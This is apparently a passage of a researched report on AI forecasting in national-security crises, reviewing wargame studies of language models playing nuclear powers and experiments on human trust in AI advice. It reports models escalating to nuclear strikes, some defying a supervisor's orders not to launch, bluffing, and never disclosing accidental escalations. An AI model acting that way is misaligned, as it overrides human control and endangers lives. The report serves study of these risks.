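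The senators want standards strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", especially where the intelligence might lead to action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No intelligence service has met that standard with human analysts. Applied literally, it would keep AI out of intelligence reports, since nobody can guarantee that a model won't make mistakes. In their letter, the senators also criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security, and for an AI strategy that treats governance as an obstacle to speed.

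The Pentagon and the inspectors general do not appear to have answered publicly by early December 2026, and China's foreign ministry does not seem to have commented. CNN published the story six days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit. The Jerusalem Post reported that he and President Trump were expected to discuss AI during the visit. Because the boarding did not take place, both governments may have preferred not to start the visit with an argument about it.

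### A claim about cargo, not a forecast

The analyst's report was about what a ship contained, not what China would do next, so it was not an escalation forecast. A boarding party could have tested it by opening the containers. It could not have been self-fulfilling, because boarding the ship would not have put nuclear components in its hold. No adversary is known to have reacted, so there was no feedback loop. The incident is evidence for an earlier step, in which an AI system's assessment leads a military to act.

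A boarding could still have started a loop. China might have sent warships to escort its merchant ships through the region. American analysts who still believed in the smuggling could then have taken the escorts as a sign that China was protecting secret cargo, although China would have had the same reason to protect ships carrying rice. If the Americans had responded to this false confirmation by stopping more ships, a forecast of a naval clash with China could have become self-fulfilling, even though it began with an error about cargo.

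It is hard to say how close this came to war. The phrase "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident. Fighting would have required further decisions in both capitals, and finding harmless cargo would have given the Americans a reason to apologise and leave. The greatest danger might have come during the boarding, if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, because officers on the spot would then have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

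## Language models playing national leaders in simulated crises

The analyst in the ship incident asked a chatbot about cargo. An officer could as easily ask one what an adversary will do next, or how to respond. To study how language models might answer, researchers had them play the leaders of rival states. Armed forces already use models to advise the people who plan strategy, although "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", as Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

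Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2024 with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the results. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in games that started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

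*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first, and that the researchers found no pattern that would predict when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to.

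### Payne's nuclear crisis game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to forecasting, because each model had to predict its opponent's next move before choosing its own. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. State Alpha had more warheads, and State Beta had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models' makers have since replaced all three.

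Each turn, the model first assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and rates its own confidence. Finally, it announces an intention, which may be a bluff, and chooses an action. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's move until the next turn.

The possible actions form an escalation ladder of 30 steps. Payne scores them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models see only descriptions of the steps, not the scores. All-out conventional war scores 100, and a first tactical nuclear strike, a limited attack on a military target, scores 450. The side that chooses the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear moves, even signals, also carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an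 accident that raises the move by up to three steps. The opponent sees the result but isn't told that it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The 95 per cent includes every game in which a side reached 450 or above, but two of the steps above 450 are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a model threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower than 95 per cent.

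It is also a rate per game, and a game contained about 31 decisions. Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above that came before a game's last turn. The last turns could add 42 at most, so models made such moves in roughly 4 to 11 per cent of their 658 decisions. Even at 4 per cent, if each decision were independent, nearly three-quarters of games would contain at least one:

$$1-0.96^{31}\approx 0.72$$

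Models could therefore produce the headline figure while choosing something else most of the time. The figure is still alarming, because one nuclear strike is enough to change a war and the opponent de-escalated after only 4 of those 28 moves. No model chose any of the eight steps that made a concession. The most conciliatory step they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time.

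There were three all-out strategic attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two happened when GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident escalated it to an all-out attack.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six appearances without a deadline (Payne counts its game against itself twice) and in all eight with one.

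The contrast is too large to be due to chance, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The longer games were about alliances and rising powers. In a deadline game called Regime Survival, the briefing warns that defeat means the leaders' imprisonment or execution and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 might have escalated because of the deadline, the higher stakes, or both.

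In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, with the first attack ending the game. He changed only what the players knew about the game's length. When they did not know how long it would last, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in war. When they knew there were ten rounds, all 80 ended in war. In the last round, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so each expects the other to attack. That removes the reason for restraint in the ninth round, then in the eighth, and so on back to the start.

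This reasoning cannot fully explain Payne's results, because the models in the longer games also knew that play would stop after 40 turns. A nearer deadline may have left GPT-5.2 no time to recover lost territory. Chupilkin also found that letting the players exchange messages, with nothing to stop them lying, cut the share of wars to 42.5 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström's model of fearful leaders also suggested that such talk can help.

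### Two forecasts on turn 19

One Regime Survival game, between GPT-5.2 as Alpha and Gemini as Beta, shows how forecasts entered the decisions. The game had a 20-turn limit, and GPT-5.2 was losing territory as the end approached. On turn 17 it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it did. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault.

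For turn 19, Gemini, playing Beta, forecast that GPT-5.2, playing Alpha, would choose all-out conventional war (step 100). It reasoned that Alpha feared Beta's nuclear superiority and was bluffing. GPT-5.2 predicted that Gemini would expand its nuclear attacks, and wrote that failing to match them would leave Alpha open to coercion, permanent loss of territory and a coup. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes (step 725), which it called "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned them into an attack on Beta's capital and population centres.

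Gemini's forecast was 625 points below what GPT-5.2 chose, even before the accident. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but the reasoning he quotes from that turn is about the deadline and the attack GPT-5.2 expected, and includes no such plan. That expected attack helped justify a nuclear strike. Readers cannot tell whether the expectation was correct because Payne does not report what Gemini did on turn 19.

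### Whether wrong forecasts preceded escalation

Payne measured every forecast against the opponent's actual move on the ladder.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The 50-point test is lenient at the bottom of the ladder and strict at the top. A model that forecast a full-scale conventional assault (step 80) would pass if the opponent only imposed sweeping economic sanctions (step 30). Confusing the two highest threats (850 and 950) would count as a miss, even though a commander would care far less about that error.

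Wrong forecasts came just before some of the worst escalation. Gemini made one on turn 19. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. These errors cannot have provoked the attacks, because the attacker had no access to the forecast. The errors left the forecaster unprepared, much as Israel was in October 1973.

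For a forecast to be self-fulfilling, a model would have to predict too much aggression and escalate as a result. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression on average, and Payne suggests this may explain its aggressive responses. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression and held back when it had no deadline. Claude does not fit this pattern, because its forecasts had almost no bias, yet it reached 450 or above in 86 per cent of its games, more often than either of the other two models.

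Payne does not compare what models did after accurate forecasts with what they did after mistaken ones, so the study cannot settle the question. Other researchers could make the comparison, because he has put the results online, with 90 items of data for each turn. They would need to account for the game's rules, which required each model to explain how its action related to its forecast and to justify any action below the opponent's predicted level as the best strategy. These requirements may have encouraged models to match the level they predicted.

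The models made a clearer error when an escalation was accidental, which happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents took the accidents as evidence of aggressive character.

### Settings and instructions that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less warlike. They replayed the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each version ten times.

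| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice on how escalation happens | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks no longer occurred in any of the ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

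Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more predictable, which is safer only if its usual answer is safe. It therefore helps mainly against rare, extreme choices. If a model picks between two words, "attack" with a probability of 2 per cent and "talks" with 98, setting the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the chance of "attack" falls to about 0.04 per cent. But if the chance of "attack" started at 60 per cent, the same setting would raise it to 69 per cent, and a temperature close to zero would make an attack nearly certain.

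The instruction to de-escalate has a different drawback. Elbaum and Panter measured escalation but not how well the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. If an officer gave the same instruction to a model that estimates the chance of attack, the model might understate a real danger, leaving the officer with fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

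### Support at home and the chance of victory

A model's advice also depends on the estimates in its briefing. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. He wrote five scenarios resembling recent conflicts and varied seven facts in each, with a high and a low version of every fact. This produced 640 briefings, each of which he ran 100 times.

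The average rating was 35. High public support at home raised it by about 26 points, and a high chance of quick victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10. Military deaths, economic damage and civilian deaths had smaller effects, and civilian deaths had the smallest. The rating would average about 11 if support and the chance of victory were both low, and about 59 if both were high.

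Other models of the time mostly gave priority to the same two facts, but their average willingness to intervene ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still a useful warning about chains of forecasts. Somebody has to supply the chance of victory. If one program estimates it and another uses that estimate to recommend a course of action, an error in the estimate can lead the second program to recommend war even if it makes no mistake of its own.

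### The same model in different experiments

In August 2026 Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend one of several options to a real state. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were far more common, making up between 8 and 22 per cent of answers for most models.

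The models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. Researchers put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked a model the same question could therefore get very different advice.

The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. An analyst using such a model to play an adversary would still need to know how much of its forecast came from the evidence and how much from the country's name.

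By contrast, a third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave nine models the last move of a board game in which launching a nuclear weapon always won and the opponent could not retaliate. Even when the model's side was already certain to win, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. All three experiments tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared.

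| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Make one move, where launching guarantees victory | 100% of English runs when already winning |
| Payne, with a deadline | Win territory within 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Payne, without a deadline | Win territory within 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, with no score | Under 2% of answers |

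Payne's rows again include the highest threats, and the researchers used different settings. Even so, a buyer who saw only one row would badly misjudge how GPT-5.2 behaves.

### Why the models escalate

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, blame the training text in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that far less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. The models that helped Johnson write his fictional crises would have learned from the same writing.

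Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which models could write their own moves and set their own goals. The models avoided war, even when Red was given extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out the other explanations.

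Payne's rules give a player good reason to escalate. Suppose a side that is behind on the last turn has a 5 per cent chance of winning by conventional means and a 50 per cent chance if it uses nuclear weapons, with a 20 per cent risk that all-out nuclear war follows. If $L$ is the cost of that war, measured in victories, the strike is worth it when

$$0.50-0.05>0.20L,\qquad L<2.25$$

Any sane leader would give up far more than 2.25 victories to save the country's cities, but Payne's game does not count civilian deaths. A nuclear exchange destroys only forces, and the game ends if both sides launch everything at once. Chupilkin's game, in which players either attack or do nothing, also favors attacking, because a successful surprise attack is the best outcome. In Schelling's game, peace was worth twice as much as a successful attack, so players would strike only out of fear.

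The wording of a prompt can also affect how much models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Escalation fell back close to its earlier level when the prompt stressed international law and Greenlanders' right to decide their future. Touchent found that instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When the model was told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent.

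The Japanese result also gives some support to the training-text explanation. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims, and Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral duty and human lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. But five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

GPT-5.2 almost always avoided nuclear use in one experiment and always chose it in another. It had learned from the same text both times, so the rules and wording of the experiments must account for much of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave opposite answers to the same prompt, which must come from how their developers built and trained them. Payne thinks that rewarding models for answers people like gives them a preference for restraint, which a desperate enough situation can override. GPT-4-Base's behaviour in Rivera's game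 fits that idea. Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite view to Payne, that this training makes models escalate.

League and Dawson propose a way to separate some of these causes. Researchers would keep the model version and scenario fixed, then vary whether the model has a goal and whether it picks its moves from a menu or writes its own. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

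### A false warning given to both sides

One of Payne's scenarios, First Strike Fear, comes close to testing a self-fulfilling forecast. Before either side has made a move, each leader reads in the briefing that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack, may launch within hours, and will probably win if it strikes first.

In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4. GPT-5.2 had announced a "Final Nuclear Warning" three turns in a row while stepping up its use of nuclear weapons, and Gemini cited this as evidence that the announcements were cover for a first strike. Gemini's conclusion looks like false confirmation, because a frightened leader who had read the same warning might have behaved the same way.

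Claude responded differently when it played Gemini. It noticed that its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and wrote that acting on a mistake could cause the nuclear exchange it wanted to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and Gemini de-escalated in turn. The predicted strike did not come, though Claude later built up its own pressure and won.

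These games had no comparison group without the warning, so they cannot show how many of the attacks the warning caused. None of these experiments can show what a government would do, either. A model suffers no harm when it loses its capital in a game, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, and that studying how people behave in a nuclear crisis requires human players.

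As in Johnson's Taiwan scenario, opponents in Payne's game saw only each other's announcements and moves, not the forecasts behind them. Such games would allow a randomised test that no government would run in a real nuclear crisis. Researchers could warn one side of a 20 per cent chance of attack in a random half of the games and an 80 per cent chance in the other half, hide the warning from the opponent, and count how often the opponent attacked. A higher count after the 80 per cent warnings would mean that the forecast had helped to cause the attacks.

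## People in wargames and experiments with AI advice

An official who receives an AI forecast during a crisis could defer to it, ignore it or question it. The admiral in Johnson's Taiwan story defers at once. The Carnegie Endowment offered an imaginary AI adviser to a group of real experts, who started by asking questions.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe an exercise in which they asked technology and regional specialists to work through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, because leaders would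 have to check its output in addition to their other work.

Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise is weak evidence about delay. Their published account doesn't give the number of participants or their decision times, and it mentions no comparison group that worked without the assistant. Technology experts who have come to discuss AI will naturally ask how it works, but a duty officer who has used the same system every day for a year might not. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with Hoover that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Chivvis and Kavanagh mention no rules or consequences, so their experts may have faced no penalty for hesitating.

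The same experts could also imagine deferring to an AI. One compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict either. The experts also found China's intentions much harder to read when the scenario put an AI system in charge of Chinese decisions, because they could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen a move. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite a separate experiment in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI.

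### Schneider's crisis games

Schneider's games at Hoover have the rules and consequences that Carnegie's exercise seems to have lacked, but they are about an AI weapon, not an AI forecast. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider co-wrote, reports on 214 players with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. In 48 teams, they advised the US president while a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation.

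Each team first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had a lot of training or little. Neither factor had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams then learned that China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo, which did change their choices.

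The players may still have cared about the weapon's accuracy. If the teams split evenly, about 24 heard that the weapon was accurate and 24 that it was not. With so few teams, if 50 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other would really choose some action, a standard test would detect that difference only about three times in ten. The effect of China's behaviour was probably large, since it was detected with the same number of teams.

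In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes playing a version of the game in autumn 2025 with congressional staffers and China specialists. His team played senior Chinese commanders, who had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that coordinated the defences of all their ships and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. They switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and killed American personnel anyway. According to Keating, every group kept a person in control of firing, however dangerous the crisis became.

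In both versions the script overrode the players' caution, so the games cannot show whether that caution would have prevented the accident, or whether the person who gives the final order would question the machine's account of events. An officer who refuses to let a machine fire can still rely on its advice. In 2026, people approved every step towards boarding the Chinese ship based on a chatbot's mistake. Keating notes that the general commanding US forces in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions.

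### Language models in the same game

Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of human players in the same scenario. All three are now old. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of the game's 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the human teams on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

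The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices.

Human teams that chose de-escalation in the first move acted aggressively in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o's teams. Anyone using GPT-4o to predict the human teams would therefore have overestimated how often the restrained ones turned aggressive by about 21 percentage points. This matters if planners use a model to forecast how a rival's leaders will behave.

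NATO has nevertheless tried using AI to play the adversary. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame designed to test whether AI could usefully simulate an opponent, since human experts who can play one are expensive and hard to find. A simulated leadership that never argues would be a poor guide to a real one. In October 1973, for example, Israel's intelligence analysts were divided, though their leaders did not know it.

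### Who accepts wrong advice

No one can be certain what a team should have done in a fictional crisis, so researchers measure trust in AI with tasks that have a right answer. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and algorithm aversion, the unjustified distrust of a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

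People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overrate it, while people who know more recognise its limits.

But switching may have been reasonable. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to an adviser, and an officer who has no idea what an adversary intends is in much the same position.

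Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing hardly affected the civilians.

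West Point's training may explain why the cadets and civilians differed. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right against the civilians' 52 per cent, but the two groups still differed after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They could not adjust for the traits that lead people to choose a military academy. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

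The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejections of correct advice made up about 45 per cent of the trials, which sounds like strong evidence of algorithm aversion. However, the analysis seems to count people who had no reason to switch. Each civilian played five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round came with AI advice, so the expected number of trials is

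$$702\times 5\times\tfrac{4}{9}=1560$$

The analysis includes 1,592 civilian trials, so it apparently covers every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice, so real aversion may have been much rarer than the analysis suggests.

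Both kinds of error have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles failed. Units habitually relied on the automatic settings, and three people died. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

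Experience offers less protection when the evidence is ambiguous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
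|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The cadets had committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. They also had a chart of aircraft features to check, and an intelligence officer looking at fuel convoys has no equivalent. The ten correct suggestions that the radiologists saw first may also have led them to trust the later ones. Self-fulfilling forecasts can build up a similar record and win officers' trust, even though they came true partly because people acted on them.

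Expertise can also make people more willing to take advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations about cyber threats. They tended to disagree when they thought a recommendation came from AI, but students who knew more about security tended to agree. The recommendations came from real reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, so the more expert students may simply have recognised good advice.

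### Deadlines, stakes and confidence

People generally rely more on a machine when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed pathology images with AI help. Their reliance, measured by how far they moved their own estimates towards the AI's, averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a modest increase of about an eighth.

It is less clear that a deadline makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* tested people using an automated face-recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 per cent under low time pressure, 45 per cent under medium and 44 per cent under high. The differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

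A person's confidence in their own answer seems to matter more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person and an AI gave different answers to a reasoning puzzle. People who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the most confident. Only 27 people took part, and this was an exploratory analysis done after the experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* found a similar but weaker pattern for confidence before the AI's help, but people who were more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more. An officer who sounds sure after reading a forecast may therefore have got that confidence from the forecast.

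*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in how people treated AI advice at high and low stakes, though the trend was towards deferring more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher. No laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear crisis, so this is weak evidence of what a president would do. The same experiment found that people who took longer to decide rejected more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. If leaders behave the same way, giving them more time would prevent some responses to false alarms but also lead them to dismiss more real warnings.

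*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people how confident the AI was helped them follow its correct advice and resist its wrong advice. This can work only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident, and nobody can yet check that for a system that forecasts war. In Johnson's story, the figure on Starfire's display makes the admiral less careful.

Crisis staffs are also likely to be tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people looking for undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, and when they were tired they became more confident in their false alarms.

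Carnegie's experts and Johnson's admiral could therefore both be realistic. The experts were confident specialists who had never used the system and, as far as the published account shows, had no deadline. The admiral believes there is no time for doubt, has to interpret ambiguous evidence, and relies on a system already in service. There is some experimental evidence that each of these conditions makes people defer to AI advice, though mostly from small studies outside the military. None of these experiments combined all three conditions or asked people to judge whether another country was about to attack.

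### Faster analysis and shorter deliberation

The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) notes that AI may reduce the time needed to detect a threat and coordinate a response. It also warns that decision-support systems could push leaders to react faster, which would increase the risk of miscalculation.

Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up staff work. In a wargame described in Small Wars Journal, two groups of 16 student officers used AI to test their plans. Together they completed nine turns in under three hours, or about 40 minutes a turn for each group. Groups without AI completed at most two turns in the same period, or at least 90 minutes a turn. The AI also ran hundreds of simulations in every turn. The turn counts measure how fast the groups worked, but not whether they chose better plans or thought about them for longer.

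Suppose a commander has 90 minutes to respond to a warning, and the staff needs 60 of them for analysis, leaving 30 for discussion. If software cuts the analysis to 10 minutes, the commander could spend 80 minutes questioning the result. But if the commander comes to expect quick decisions and acts 10 minutes after the result appears, discussion falls from 30 minutes to 10. The adversary then sees forces move 70 minutes sooner and may feel it has to respond just as quickly.

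To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to record when the forecast appeared, when people began discussing it and when they decided. The total time from warning to decision is not enough, because it gets shorter in the second case but could stay the same in the first.

### The experiment with two forecasting teams

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from early 2023 that come closest to testing a loop between rivals. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power called Green State. Its rival, Purple State, threatened and then attacked Green's ally. One randomly chosen group of players knew how extensively Purple used AI, while the other knew only that Purple had some AI. Their briefings were otherwise identical.

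Players in both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple. They realised that Purple's AI warning systems might classify it as a step towards war, but they decided it was worth the risk. Some expected direct contact between the governments to prevent a misunderstanding. They also thought that a system trained on past crises would treat surveillance as common and war as rare. This would be true of a system that gave base rates their proper weight, but Starfire did not.

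CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in their first responses or in how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. After Purple launched large conventional attacks in the third round, the group that did not know its AI capabilities hit back harder. Some of its players argued for "escalating to de-escalate". CSIS suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI could be a new source of escalation. But the report makes at least six comparisons between the groups. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four:

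$$1-0.95^6\approx 0.26$$

CSIS had also scripted Purple's moves to make the crisis escalate. Nobody was playing Purple, so it could not misread Green's surveillance or be reassured by Green's diplomacy. The games tested what people do when they know a rival has AI, and the players had no forecast of their own to act on.

A direct test would give two human teams their own forecasting systems. Each team would see the other's alerts and troop movements but not its forecasts. Other pairs of teams would play the same crisis with the same evidence but no forecasts. The researchers would record each team's private estimate of the chance of attack, how long it took to decide, how high it raised its alert level and whether it struck first. A third set of games could use systems that account for how the other side reacts to a team's own moves. If those games escalated less than the ones with ordinary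 forecasts, false confirmation would be part of the cause.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. One obstacle is its size, because players in the same game influence one another, and each game therefore counts as a single observation. Suppose one side strikes first in 20 per cent of games without forecasts and 40 per cent of games with them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind. With four people on each team, that is 1,280 players:

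$$160\times 2\times 4=1280$$

Wargames can involve hundreds of people. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reported on a wargame about cyber weapons and nuclear stability with 580 players. An experiment that measured alert levels would probably need fewer games than one that counted first strikes, because every game produces an alert level in every round, even if nobody attacks.

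## Proposals for keeping forecasts from driving a crisis

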